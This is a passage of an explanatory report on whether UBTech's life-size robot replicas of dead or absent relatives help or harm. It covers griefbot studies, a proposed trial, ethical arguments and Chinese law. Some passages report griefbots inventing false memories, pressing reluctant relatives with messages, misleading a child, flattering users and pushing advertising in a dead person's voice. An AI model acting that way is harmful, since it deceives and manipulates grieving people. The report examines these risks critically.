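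A replica could make two of their symptoms worse. It could strengthen their longing by answering it every time they switched it on, and it might make the death harder to believe. However, avoiding reminders is also a symptom, and therapists often treat it by helping patients face what they avoid. A man who cannot look at a picture of his dead wife might benefit from a few planned meetings with a replica of her. Another man might use the same robot to pretend that his wife is alive.

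Therapists already use imagined conversations with the dead. Robert Neimeyer of the University of Memphis told Scientific American that he sometimes asks a patient to picture the dead person sitting nearby, "fully healed of the mental and physical pain" of their life. The magazine's writer tried an AI version of a difficult father and felt less bitter about him afterward. In Neimeyer's sessions, though, a therapist decides when to start the conversation and can end it, while a family with a donated U1 would have to do both themselves.

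### What griefbot users say

*The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first studies of mourners who had used chatbots. The researchers recruited ten mourners through Facebook, Reddit and other forums and interviewed each for about an hour. Around half had used a chatbot copy of the person who died, and the rest talked to a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner.

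Two 2026 studies focus on copies of people. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan interviewed people who had used a copy for at least a month. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues built copies for their participants and watched the participants chat with them. One version spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about that person.

| Study | Participants | What they used | Time spent with it |
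|---|---|---|---|
| Xygkou and colleagues | 10 mourners, nine of them men, mostly in the United States | Project December, Replika or a home-made chatbot | From a few hours in total to occasional use over five years |
| Li and Lan | 26 people in China, aged 17 to 40, 20 of them women | Mostly the general chatbot Doubao | 1 to 24 months |
| Manning and colleagues | 16 adults aged 22 to 50 | GPT-4 replies, which a researcher checked before sending | Two text chats of about 20 minutes each |

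Most participants in all three studies found the conversations comforting. They liked talking late at night, without tiring their friends or being told it was time to move on. One woman in China felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the copy, she felt that her grandmother was forgiving her, though she knew it was not real. A participant in the American chats, whose grandmother had died five years earlier, said she was "getting the closure I needed so bad".

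Many mourners said the chatbot added to their social lives rather than replacing them, although Xygkou and colleagues had worried that they would withdraw from other people. One woman who talked to a copy of her father still found her friends and family more helpful. A man who used a copy of his fiancée said he wanted to "refresh my memory, so that I could connect with the memory". This sounds close to an internal bond, with the chatbot prompting his memory of her.

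None of these studies can show that a griefbot helps people recover. The researchers did not compare users with similar mourners who had no griefbot, and grief often eases without one. They also recruited people who already used such software or were willing to try it, so anyone who hated the idea or gave up after one upsetting conversation was unlikely to take part. Even real recordings affect mourners differently. *The Sound of Grief* describes mourners on Reddit who found a dead relative's voicemails comforting and others who found them too painful.

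### Mistakes and false memories

Users often cared more about tone than about facts. When the copy of one man's stepfather greeted him in a way the stepfather never would have, he could not get back into the conversation and felt "that's not him anymore". A replica's face and body would give it many more ways to fail like this.

Other users excused the mistakes. One man in China blamed his chatbot's poor memory on his uncle's age. But Li and Lan found that errors could be useful because they reminded users that they were talking to software. If so, making a replica more accurate would remove some of the reminders that help its owner keep a distance from it.

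A notice that the robot is not the real person might not create that distance either. In Manning and colleagues' study, many people addressed the chatbot as "grandma" or "grandpa" even when it was clearly speaking about their grandparent in the third person. They knew their grandparent was dead, but they had come to talk to them and kept doing so however the chatbot referred to itself.

The Chinese interviews also suggest that a copy can change how people remember the dead. One woman said she was gradually forgetting her father's stubbornness and sternness because she did not want him to be like that. Another showed her AI grandmother an old photograph. The chatbot replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf, and she began to wonder whether it had happened and she had forgotten it.

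People often idealise the dead without any technology, and an invented detail about a scarf may do little damage. A false story about a will or a family quarrel could do more. Hearing it from a robot with a dead grandmother's face and voice might make it more believable, though nobody has tested this.

### The risk of dependence

All 16 participants in the American chats said they would use the technology again, but almost all worried about what it would do to their grieving relatives, according to CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost*. One woman thought her brother might become addicted to asking a copy why the person had died, when "no answer would ever be enough". These worries were predictions, and people often see weaknesses in relatives more readily than in themselves. The participants also had only two short chats, which was too little for them to know whether they would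 become dependent.

The people in these studies also had much less contact with a copy than a U1's owner would. The three Project December users whom Xygkou and colleagues interviewed spent about 3 to 11 hours with it in total. A U1 runs for two to four hours on a charge, so a family that used one charge a day would pass 11 hours within a week. UBTech also promises long-term companionship, whereas the griefbot company Séance AI meant its chatbot to give a short-term sense of closure (Undark, 2024).

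None of the 52 people in the three studies had lost a child. Most of the American participants were mourning a grandparent. One man had lost his wife, but he used Replika as a new partner rather than as a copy of her. Jang Ji-sung's single meeting with a virtual version of her daughter is one of the few public cases that resemble what a bereaved parent might experience with a replica.

### Treatment trials

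*Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (Soh, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 articles and reports reductions in grief and depression. But it combines griefbots with online support groups, memorial sites and therapy, so the reductions are not good evidence that copies of the dead help. The evidence for ordinary online support is stronger. Finucane et al. (2024) examined 35 individual studies and four earlier reviews in *A rapid review of the evidence for online interventions for bereavement support*, and concluded that such support reduces grief and depression.

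*Virtual rescripting after loss using deepfake technology in prolonged grief treatment* (Petkovski et al., 2026) describes a planned trial in which nine people with prolonged grief will use a deepfake of the person they lost to rework a painful memory. Each will have three sessions with a therapist over five weeks, only one of them with the deepfake. They will fill in weekly questionnaires for five to seven weeks beforehand so that the researchers can see whether their grief changes when treatment starts. Even a good result would not show that people should keep a replica at home.

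Lonneke Lenferink, a Dutch grief researcher, told van Dam in *Rouwen met AI* that nobody yet knows which people a chatbot of a dead person works for. She concluded that anyone using one now is taking a risk.

### Older people with absent relatives

UBTech also intends the replicas for older people whose relatives are alive but far away. The nearest medical precedent is *simulated presence therapy*, in which carers play recordings of family members to people with dementia. In the recordings, the family members usually recall happy shared memories.

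In *Simulated presence therapy for dementia*, Abraha and colleagues (2020) found only three suitable trials, with 144 care-home residents in total. Effects on behaviour were mixed and depended on how the researchers measured it. In two trials, family recordings did no better than music chosen for the resident. The reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality and drew no conclusion about whether the therapy works.

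One hospital trial was slightly more encouraging. *Supportive Interventions Involving Family Carers of Patients With Delirium Superimposed on Dementia* reports that 126 agitated, delirious patients watched a one-minute video from their family, watched a one-minute nature video or had usual care. The family video reduced agitation a little. But real relatives recorded the messages, and the researchers measured the effect for only half an hour afterwards.

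Studies of companion robots have involved more people, but most of the robots have looked like animals. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested Paro, a robotic baby seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some residents had the working robot three times a week for ten weeks, some had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and some had usual care. The working seal held residents' attention better than the switched-off seal and gave them more pleasure than usual care. The three groups did not differ on a standard questionnaire about agitation.

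Paro, a robot seal, may do more for loneliness. In a 2013 trial by Hayley Robinson and colleagues, 40 residents of a New Zealand retirement home either spent time with the seal or joined other activities. Over 12 weeks, loneliness fell in the seal group compared with the other group. However, residents spent time with the seal in a group, and it gave them something to talk about. A replica of a son in an older person's flat might not do the same, and could give that person one less reason to go out.

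A living relative who is away can still call, so a replica of that person should be compared with regular remote contact, like that in the Thrive trial. *The effects of virtual reality and video conferencing* describes the trial, in which researchers recruited parents with memory problems from 23 senior living communities. Each parent met an adult child once a week for four weeks, either in virtual reality or by video call. A replica would cost at least 119,800 yuan, which would be poorly spent if the robot was better than nothing but worse than a weekly call.

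### Children apart from a parent

There is very little evidence on children. Ishiguro's daughter, who found her father's robot double scary, met it only for a short experiment. One man in Xygkou and colleagues' study built a chatbot of his dead father and let his elder daughter talk to it on special days. She had never met her grandfather and came away with questions. The chatbot could not answer some of them, so her father explained things himself. This seems a sensible way to introduce a child to a griefbot, but it depended on a parent being there, which many of UBTech's intended recipients lack.

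Research on copies of living people is mostly ethical discussion, such as *Non-death loss and GenAI* (2026), rather than trials. There is more evidence on contact with real parents. Joanne Tarasuik and colleagues (2011) briefly separated children aged 17 months to 5 years from a parent. The children played alone for longer when they could see and talk to the parent by video. This suggests that a parent's face and voice can reassure a child from outside the room, but the parent on the screen was real and knew the child.

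Manning, whose sister died when they were children, told CU Boulder it was "a very scary thought" that at age 11 he might have talked to a copy of her alone at night. A child might also struggle to tell the robot's promises from the parent's. If a replica of an absent father said "I'll see you at New Year" and the father did not come, the child could blame him for breaking a promise he never made.

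### Loneliness and AI companions

Studies of AI companions have included many more people than studies of griefbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the best-known experiment, in which a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

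At first, the chatbot's voice versions seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

The most widely reported result was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because the researchers set the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. The experiment also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

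Other experiments have measured the immediate and longer-term effects of talking to an AI companion. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube. The effect reappeared each day over a week. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) followed 183 people for three weeks. Half talked to a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day and half played word games. They found no significant difference in social health between the two groups.

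In that study, people who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more. They also wanted company the most, so loneliness may explain both their view of the chatbot and the effects they reported. A replica is about as humanlike as a companion machine can be, and UBTech would be giving it to people chosen because they are alone.

Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that varied in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, in experiments with more than 3,500 people. Over four weeks, users of the more relationship-seeking versions enjoyed them less but showed growing signs of attachment, such as wanting to keep an AI companion in future. A month of use brought no detectable improvement in their mental or social health.

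These results make it risky to judge a replica by whether its owner wants to keep it. A widow might dread returning the replica of her husband even if it had stopped making her feel better months before. A family's gratitude in the first week, which UBTech would be most likely to film, would be even weaker evidence that the replica helps.

### How far the evidence applies to a life-size copy

All these results come from text, voices, recordings or machines that look nothing like a relative. A replica might be more comforting than any of them because it can hold someone's gaze and respond to touch. Its body might also make dependence worse, or be so unsettling that people stop using it before they become dependent. The findings on chatbots therefore cannot show whether a replica's effects would be stronger or weaker.

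A replica's software could affect a user as much as its body. One man in Xygkou and colleagues' study, who used the Replika app as a friend, complained that it had started acting as though it was angry with him. He could not work out why and found this frustrating. If an update made a replica of a woman's mother cold or irritable, the woman could feel rejected by her mother.

### A trial that could test a replica

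The first study should be small. Researchers could copy the design of the Dutch deepfake trial and give replicas to about ten bereaved adults at different times. If each person's grief changed soon after their own robot arrived, the robot would be a more likely cause than the passing of time or a public holiday. Participants would begin with short sessions with a therapist and take the robot home only if these went well.

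A larger trial would then need three groups, with people assigned at random:

- a U1 with the dead person's face and voice;
- a standard U1 with one of UBTech's own faces and voices;
- an established online grief therapy, with no robot.

Comparing the two robot groups would show whether copying the person makes any difference, since any talking machine might relieve loneliness. Comparing the replica group with the therapy group would show whether a replica is better than existing help. People in the robot groups should be able to see a therapist if they need one. Participants would know which robot they had, but the clinicians who assess their grief would not need to know.

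The planned trial in *Mobile app for prolonged grief among bereaved parents* offers a useful model for choosing participants. It accepts parents whose child died between one and ten years earlier and who have raised levels of prolonged grief. It excludes anyone with current suicidal thoughts or psychosis. Its researchers also aimed to detect a moderate effect, which corresponds to a difference between two groups of about half a standard deviation. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group would need roughly this many people to finish:

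2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

Some participants would drop out. In *Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy (iCBT) for Spanish-Speaking Adults with Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)* (2025), a third of the people who had therapy by video left early, as did half of those who used the online programme. If a third left the replica trial, each group would have to start with 95 people. The 100 replicas UBTech plans to donate would be enough for the group that receives them, but almost all would have to go to bereaved adults who agreed to take part. A separate trial for lonely older people would need more robots.

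The main outcome should be the severity of grief after 12 months, measured with a standard questionnaire. Researchers should also measure depression, loneliness, daily functioning and time spent with living people. To check for false memories, they could ask participants, before the robot arrives, to write down what they remember about the dead person, then question them about the same events a year later. Researchers could use the robot's records to find out how many hours participants used it and whether it had told them anything untrue.

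*Governing Patient-Facing AI-Generated Video in Digital Health* (Hu and Jiang, 2026) recommends screening people before they see emotionally sensitive synthetic video, checking their distress with short questionnaires, and setting rules in advance for when to stop. Replicas need at least as much care. In a trial of replicas, a clinician should pause a participant's sessions immediately if suicidal thoughts appear, or if their grief score rises by more than an agreed amount in two consecutive weekly checks. An independent committee should compare the groups when half the participants have reached six months, and end the trial if those with replicas are clearly doing worse.

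Taking the robot away could itself hurt a family, because they might experience it as a second death. The therapist should therefore plan the goodbye with them before the robot arrives. Researchers should follow every family for at least six months after the robot is gone, since someone who seemed well with the replica may start to grieve only without it.

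## Would a replica wrong the person it copies or the person who keeps it?

A replica could comfort a widow and still wrong her husband, for example by saying things he would have hated. It could also wrong the widow, even while comforting her, if the company used his voice to sell her things.

### Can anyone wrong the dead?

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because we never exist at the same time as our own death. If he was right, a robot with a dead woman's face cannot hurt her, since she will never see or hear it.

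The usual reply is that people can be wronged without feeling it. A man whose friends mock him behind his back is wronged even if he never finds out. The American philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg extended this idea to the dead. In their view, the victim is the person as they were when alive, with wishes about what would happen later. Someone who breaks a deathbed promise wrongs the woman who was alive to ask for it, rather than her dead body.

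Patrick Stokes, a philosopher at Deakin University, claims that we have a moral duty to the "digital dead", who persist in the profiles and messages they left behind. He distinguishes the self, which has experiences and ends at death, from the person, whom others know and can still remember afterwards.

Ordinary behaviour also suggests that people believe in such duties. Buben (2025), in *Digital Replacement of the Dead*, gives the example of a widower who starts dating very soon after his wife's death. Many people find this distasteful because he seems to undervalue her. However, a common belief can be mistaken, and customs about remarriage vary.

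Even if the dead cannot be harmed, as Epicurus argued, a replica could still harm the living. Dakota Digital Academy's *Ghostbots* discusses a commercial chatbot that used the name and image of a murdered young woman. Her father runs a charity in her name, and the chatbot could put off the charity's donors. *Ghostbots* answers "It depends" to the question of whether such a bot harms the dead.

Pitcher and Feinberg's reply seems to show that a replica can wrong the dead when it goes against something they wanted, but it doesn't show how serious the wrong is. According to Buben, Stokes accepts that stronger reasons can outweigh our duties to the dead, and the urgent needs of a grieving person might be one such reason.

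### Using the dead to make money

Öhman and Floridi, in *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information*, compare the data a person leaves behind to a body. Most people think it is wrong to treat a corpse merely as goods to sell, and museums already have ethical rules for handling human remains. If this "informational body" deserves similar respect, a company should not use it solely for profit. They also argue that companies have an incentive to alter it, since the most profitable version of a dead person may not be the most accurate. UBTech would be doing this if it made a mother's replica more patient than she was so that it would sell better.

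Huang (2026), in *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection*, makes a related argument about dignity. People show only part of themselves online, so a copy made from those traces can distort their character, and the dead person cannot deny anything shameful it says.

Undertakers and biographers also profit from the dead, but they can still treat them with respect, and few people object. UBTech could also be respectful, and it plans to give its 100 replicas away, although it may gain publicity from them. The argument is therefore a good reason not to use the dead in advertising or improve their characters to sell replicas, but not a reason to reject every replica that a company is paid to make.

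### Replacing a person

Stokes and Buben's main objection concerns how the living treat the dead. Buben distinguishes recollection from replacement. A photograph helps a daughter remember her mother and reminds her that her mother has gone. A replica could take over some of what her mother did, such as giving advice, so that the daughter misses her less. The argument has three steps:

1. Loving someone includes valuing them as an individual whom nothing else could replace.
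2. Using a copy to fill their place treats them as a set of functions that something else can perform.
3. Using a copy in this way therefore fails to value them as love requires.

Stokes compares getting a replica to buying a new pet of the same breed and giving it the old one's name. He also draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that we should not treat people merely as a means to our own ends.

Krueger and Osler (2022), in *Communing with the Dead Online*, agree that replacing the dead would be wrong, but think that most griefbot users aren't doing that. A chatbot offers only "thin reciprocity". A widow can tell it about her day, but she knows it has no day of its own to describe. She is playing a kind of make-believe, like people who hold imaginary conversations with the dead. The chatbot helps her keep up some old habits, while its limitations remind her that the relationship has changed.

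Buben answers that someone can replace the dead without being confused about who has died. His example is the musician Laurie Anderson, who uses an AI based on her late husband, Lou Reed, to write songs in his style. She says she knows she is not talking to him and that three-quarters of what the AI produces is "completely idiotic and stupid", but she also calls herself addicted to it. Buben thinks the AI has taken over Reed's role as her artistic partner.

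Buben is right that knowing the truth is not enough, but his conclusion seems too strong. A widow does not degrade her husband by hiring an accountant to do the tax returns he used to do. Buben would say that hiring someone new acknowledges the loss, while using a copy covers it up. But Anderson's project could also be a way of paying close attention to how Reed wrote.

It matters more whether the user still cares that the real person is missing. In *Should we fear the deathbots?*, Stokes points out that people talk to Siri without believing it is a person, because for their purposes it makes no difference whether it is one. He fears that people who grow up with such software could one day feel the same about the dead.

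Krueger and Osler were writing about chatbots, and their defence depends partly on how incomplete chatbots are. A U1 would stand in the room, respond to a hug and start conversations by itself. It would still have no life outside the household, but it would leave fewer gaps to remind its owner of the loss. Stokes has suggested programming deliberate glitches into copies of the dead as a reminder, but UBTech would have to make its product worse to do this.

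The argument about replacement thus counts much more strongly against a replica that takes a dead man's place at dinner every night than against one that his family talks to only on his birthday.

### Does consent given in life settle the matter?

A replica would be easier to defend if the dead person had agreed to it. According to Polskie Radio (2025), Tomasz Hollanek, an ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told the Polish news agency PAP that nobody can get consent from the dead. A company would therefore have to ask for consent while the person is still alive.

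*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) explores such problems through three invented services that companies could already build and sell. The scenarios cannot show how often things go wrong. In one, a woman called Bianca uses an app named MaNana to copy her grandmother Laura, who died before such apps were widely known and so never had the chance to agree or refuse.

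Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want companies to seek people's consent while they are alive. They reject a complete ban on copying dead relatives, partly because a company would struggle to check what someone had agreed to. Instead, they suggest asking the surviving relative, for example, whether the dead person ever said how they wanted to be remembered.

A grieving relative could easily click past a question about consent. UBTech could check much more carefully, because it plans only 100 replicas. It could interview every family and ask for a letter or a witness to confirm consent. The makers of an app with a million users could reasonably say that such checks are too difficult, but UBTech would have little excuse for skipping them in a programme this small.

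UBTech should not treat silence as consent. Öhman and Floridi cite a 2014 study in which most internet users preferred to have their online information destroyed after they died. The study concerned data in general and predates modern chatbots, but it suggests many people would not want a replica.

A replica may wrong the person it copies even if that person explicitly consented. Buben points out that it may still be wrong for him to punch someone who gave him permission to punch them in the face. People also cannot foresee every use of their data. A woman who agreed to a text chatbot has not agreed to a silicone body that visitors can touch. Her family follows her wishes only if they keep to the uses she had in mind. To be useful, consent should cover who may talk to the replica, what it must not discuss and when it should be shut down.

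A person's consent to being copied also doesn't commit the living to talking to the copy. In another of the invented scenarios, a dying man secretly uses a service to make a copy of himself, and after the funeral his children are invited to talk to it. His son ignores the invitation and gets a stream of reminders, some written by the copy. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore propose "mutual consent", in which the people who are meant to talk to the copy must also agree beforehand. With a life-size robot, everyone who lives in the home should have to agree.

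### Copying someone who is still alive

Krueger and Osler limit their defence to copies of the dead because they think copies of living people raise importantly different questions. One difference is that a living person can refuse to be copied. He can also be hurt by the copy, for example by learning that his former partner hugs it every evening.

If a man refuses to let his former partner have a replica of him, his refusal should be final. A company would have to process his face and voice, other people could see the replica, and it could say things he never said. It would also imitate a relationship that he may have chosen to end. His former partner might reply that she already keeps his photographs and imagines conversations with him, and needs no permission for either, but a replica involves much more than her imagination.

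A father who works in another city might gladly agree to a replica for his child. In one way, this is easier to justify than copying the dead, because he can check what the robot says, correct it and change his mind. But even with his consent, the replica could harm his relationship with the child. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, whose work Buben discusses, worry that digital copies could make people less scarce and so change how others value them. If a robot read the child a story every night in the father's voice, his own calls might come to matter less to both of them. Nobody has tested this, but the risk is a good reason to use a replica only alongside regular calls.

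### Misleading the person who keeps it

A replica could also deceive its owner, though most adults would know it was a robot. Some sellers blur the difference between the copy and the person. *Can chatbots preserve our relationships with the dead?* quotes the griefbot company Séance AI, which says it "aims to bridge the gap between life and afterlife". Still, Krueger and Osler's comparison with make-believe is a good answer to the worry about deception, because people can cry at a play without being deceived by it.

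The answer works less well for people who struggle to keep the difference in mind, such as young children and some people with dementia. In the third invented scenario, a dying mother, Anna, trains an app called Paren't to comfort her eight-year-old son, Sam. Both parents mean well. After her death, the copy tells Sam, "Mom will always be there for you", and starts to describe meeting him in person.

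Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want companies to limit such services to adults and explain the risks to users beforehand. Their age limit would exclude the children on UBTech's list of recipients. A warning would probably not be enough for an adult with dementia, who might forget it.

Sometimes a family deceives a relative on purpose. Buben describes a Chinese man named Yang who feared that news of his uncle's death would kill his ailing grandmother, so he sought a digital avatar that could video-call her, posing as her son.

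This is probably the strongest case for deception, because Yang wanted to protect a frail woman. But the lie would deprive her of the chance to mourn her son, and his relatives would have to keep it up for the rest of her life. The lie might be forgivable for a few days while she was in hospital, but a replica that "came home" to live with her would be much harder to excuse.

### A companion that always agrees

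UBTech promises a patient robot, but people value their partners partly because their partners sometimes disagree with them. Krueger and Osler give the example of someone who comes home upset about a colleague's unkind remark. A partner might share the anger or suggest a kinder interpretation, but a replica built to please would be more likely to share the anger.

Owners are arguably free to want undemanding company, and a standard U1 that never argues seems to wrong its owner no more than a dog does. A replica is different because its owner may trust its answers as if they came from the person it copies. Suppose a widow asks her husband's replica whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister, and it says yes. The replica has attributed to him an opinion he may never have held, and she may act on it because she trusted his judgement. UBTech could reduce this risk by having replicas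 decline to take sides in family disputes.

### Profiting from attachment

A company that earns more the longer people use its product has a reason to make that product hard to give up. Although they defend griefbots, Krueger and Osler warn that such a company would have an incentive to prolong grief instead of helping people through it. Huang adds that people who depend on a copy are easier targets for hidden advertising, which could limit their freedom to decide for themselves.

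Bianca's story shows how this could happen. She can't afford MaNana's fee of 50 euros a month, so she chooses a free version with advertisements. One evening, while she is cooking her grandmother Laura's spaghetti carbonara, the copy advises her to order one from a delivery service instead. Laura would never have said that, and Bianca feels she has disrespected her grandmother's memory.

UBTech's chairman, Zhou, expects household robots to recommend services. The company has not said that replicas will carry advertisements, but a recommendation in a dead mother's voice would be hard to ignore.

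The best reply is that therapists also earn money from grief, often by the hour. But a therapist has professional duties and should work towards the patient no longer needing therapy. A robot maker has no such obligation unless the law or a contract creates one.

This is the most persuasive objection because it does not depend on whether the dead can be wronged or whether the owner is confused. It is also one of the easiest to address, since UBTech could ban all selling in a replica's voice and never tie its income to hours of use.

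In *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'*, Lindemann (2022) suggests that governments could regulate griefbots as medical devices for people with prolonged grief disorder. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska consider this too restrictive and too narrow. Bianca, for instance, lost her grandmother seven years ago and is no longer grieving, so a rule about grief treatment might not protect her.

### A replica for mourning rituals

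In *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice*, Wang (2026) argues on Confucian grounds that copies of the dead are acceptable but that their use should be sharply limited. In early Chinese rites, a living person called a *shi* played the part of the dead and received offerings for them. Wooden tablets later replaced the *shi*, and families also began to use portraits. Wang thinks a robot could be the next step, and in some ways a return to the *shi*.

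He starts from two Confucian principles, that mourning calls for sorrow and sacrifice calls for reverence. Mourners should express their sorrow fully but not let it ruin their health, and rituals help them do both. A moving, speaking likeness could also help by making the dead seem present while reminding the family that they have gone. Everyday use would upset this balance. It could keep some mourners in grief and make others feel too little of it, and familiarity could lessen their respect for the dead.

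Wang shares Stokes and Buben's worry about replacement and finds a much older version of it. The 11th-century philosopher Cheng Yi opposed using portraits in sacrifices because, if a single hair was wrong, the family would be making offerings to someone else. Wang takes this as a warning against mistaking the image for the person.

Wang therefore proposes keeping the robot in an ancestral hall, real or online, and using it at set times. He cites the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, which warns that sacrificing too often leads to disrespect and too rarely to forgetting. The U1 Pro cannot walk, but that would not matter in an ancestral hall, so it could suit this plan quite well. But UBTech is selling a companion for daily life, which Wang warns against.

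The proposal assumes that the spirits of ancestors exist and can attach themselves to a robot, as they can to an ancestral tablet. Wang accepts that many modern readers will doubt this, but argues that copies of the dead need the limits of ritual anyway, which can appeal to people who do not share his beliefs. A family could bring out a grandfather's replica for the Qingming tomb-sweeping festival and put it away afterwards. But Wang weakens his proposal by suggesting an optional part in which users choose how often to talk to the robot, because some would choose to do so every day.

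Wang also notes that traditional memorials present the dead at their best, so a faithful copy of a flawed man could make his family respect him less. Öhman and Floridi would probably worry more about a flattering copy. Their concern seems stronger for a replica than for a portrait, because a replica that hides a man's temper would also give opinions as if it were him.

Huang would allow a copy as a temporary aid to remembrance, with counselling and support groups for people at risk of depending on it. He fears they could use it to escape reality and neglect the people around them. Wang objects to any fixed time limit because, he argues, shutting down the copy at the end would be like a "second death" and would hurt the family again.

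### How should a replica end?

The idea of a second death also appears in arguments for keeping what the dead leave online. The Ethics Centre's *Online grief and the digital dead* describes it as the moment when the last person who loves us dies and we disappear from memory. In Deakin University's *Online artefacts of the dead should not be deleted* (2023), Stokes says preservation should be the default.

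Even so, a family need not keep a replica running. A daughter can preserve her mother's letters and voicemail, which really came from her mother, and still switch off the robot that imitates her. Stokes defends keeping the records but is wary of turning them into a chatbot.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think companies should plan a dignified way to retire a griefbot. In one of their scenarios, Bianca can delete her account but not the copy of Laura. In another, Henry's daughter, Rebecca, finds daily conversations with his copy exhausting and asks the company, Stay, to deactivate it. Stay refuses because Henry paid for 20 years in advance.

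Researchers at the University of Cambridge propose that companies retire a copy on request, and automatically after a long period without use. The university mentions a "digital funeral" as one possible ceremony. UBTech should ask the owner before retiring an unused replica, because a widow might leave the replica of her husband switched off for a year without being ready to lose it.

A family might also lose a replica without choosing to. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round failed. It made Moxie, a robot costing about $800 that talked with children and helped them practise social skills. The robots depended on the company's servers, so they were due to stop working soon, and most parents could not expect a refund. Embodied gave parents a letter to help explain the news to their children. It later released software that let owners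 with some technical skill run the robot from a home computer.

Moxie was an invented character. If a replica of a child's dead father were lost the same way, the child would lose the father's voice a second time, perhaps with only a few days' warning. Virtual Eternity, which Öhman and Floridi describe as the first commercial project to copy people, also closed soon after attracting only about 10,000 users. UBTech is much larger than Embodied was, but it still loses money, and it could stop supporting replicas without going bankrupt.

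| Problem | What the family could lose | What UBTech could arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The skin or a motor fails | The familiar face or its movements, perhaps for weeks | Repairs at home and a spare skin from the same mould |
| The family cannot pay a fee | Conversation or memories, if these depend on a paid service | No fees for donated replicas, and a basic mode that always works |
| UBTech closes or drops the product | The large language model, updates and spare parts | Software that runs without UBTech's servers, and a copy of all the data |

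UBTech has not announced an ongoing fee for replicas. If it introduced one, a family might go without other things to avoid "losing" the person again, and the company would have unusual power to raise the price. Before they accept a robot, families should know the full cost and which functions would still work if they stopped paying.

They also need to decide what will happen to the robot's body. A U1 is expensive, so UBTech might want to take it back, fit a new face and reuse it. Before the robot leaves the house, the family should be able to remove the silicone face and choose whether to keep, bury or destroy it. UBTech should then destroy the mould and delete the cloned voice, so that nobody can make another copy without asking.

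## Who may lawfully permit a copy of a person?

In China, where UBTech sells the U1, nobody may copy a living person's face or voice without that person's consent. If the person is dead, the law lets close relatives object to a copy, but it does not clearly give anyone the power to approve one. Separate rules on companion AI, in force since 15 July 2026, protect users. One rule bans "virtual relatives" for children, which would probably make part of UBTech's donation programme illegal.

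China has not yet passed a dedicated AI law, as 人民日报's *AI换脸拟声、AI复活逝者，最高法划红线了！* (2026) points out. The rules on replicas therefore come from general statutes, regulators' measures and guidance for judges.

### Faces and voices of the living

Article 1018 of China's Civil Code defines a likeness as an outward image that identifies a particular person, in a medium such as film, sculpture or painting. A recognisable silicone head would almost certainly qualify. Article 1019 forbids anyone to make, use or publish a likeness without the person's consent, unless another law allows it. Because the ban covers making a likeness, building a replica without consent could be illegal even if the owner kept it at home.

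Article 1023 extends the rules on likeness to the voice. The Beijing Internet Court applied this protection in April 2024, in a case that Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) calls the country's first about an AI-generated voice. A voice actor had recorded audio for a company, whose rights in the recordings did not include permission to clone the voice. By the same reasoning, a woman who has kept her former partner's voice messages has no right to build a talking copy from them.

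On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, known as the Opinions. According to 央视新闻's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026), someone who uses AI to generate a recognisable digital figure of a person without consent, and then uses or publishes it, infringes that person's rights. For voices, using recordings without consent to generate a recognisable imitation is enough to infringe.

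Arguing that a robot is not a "virtual digital" figure, the term used in the Opinions, would not help UBTech much, because the Civil Code already protects the face and the rule on voices does not depend on the kind of machine speaking.

### Relatives of the dead

Article 994 of the Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over harm to the person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. Other close relatives, such as siblings and grandparents, can sue only if there is no spouse or child and both parents are dead. The Opinions confirm that this right covers "AI resurrection", so relatives can sue anyone who harms a dead person's name, likeness or reputation by making or using a digital likeness of that person without authorisation.

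The Opinions do not specify whose authorisation counts. The obvious candidates are the relatives who could sue over an unauthorised copy, but Article 994 gives them a right to act against harm, which is different from owning the person's likeness and licensing it. Relatives may also disagree. A widow might want a replica of her husband while their son objects. Both belong to the first group of relatives, and the Code doesn't rank one above the other.

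The son would probably have to show more than that he dislikes the robot. If his mother kept a respectful replica at home, a judge might find no harm to his father's likeness or reputation. If UBTech showed the same robot in an advertisement, the son would have a much stronger case.

Another gap is the voice, which neither Article 994 nor the Opinions' passage on the dead mentions. Both lists end with "etc.", so a court could easily add it. The Supreme People's Court says in its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), that it left some questions open because there was not yet enough agreement on them.

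Under Article 994, an unmarried partner who lived with the dead person for 20 years has no right to sue, but an estranged father does.

### Data the dead leave behind

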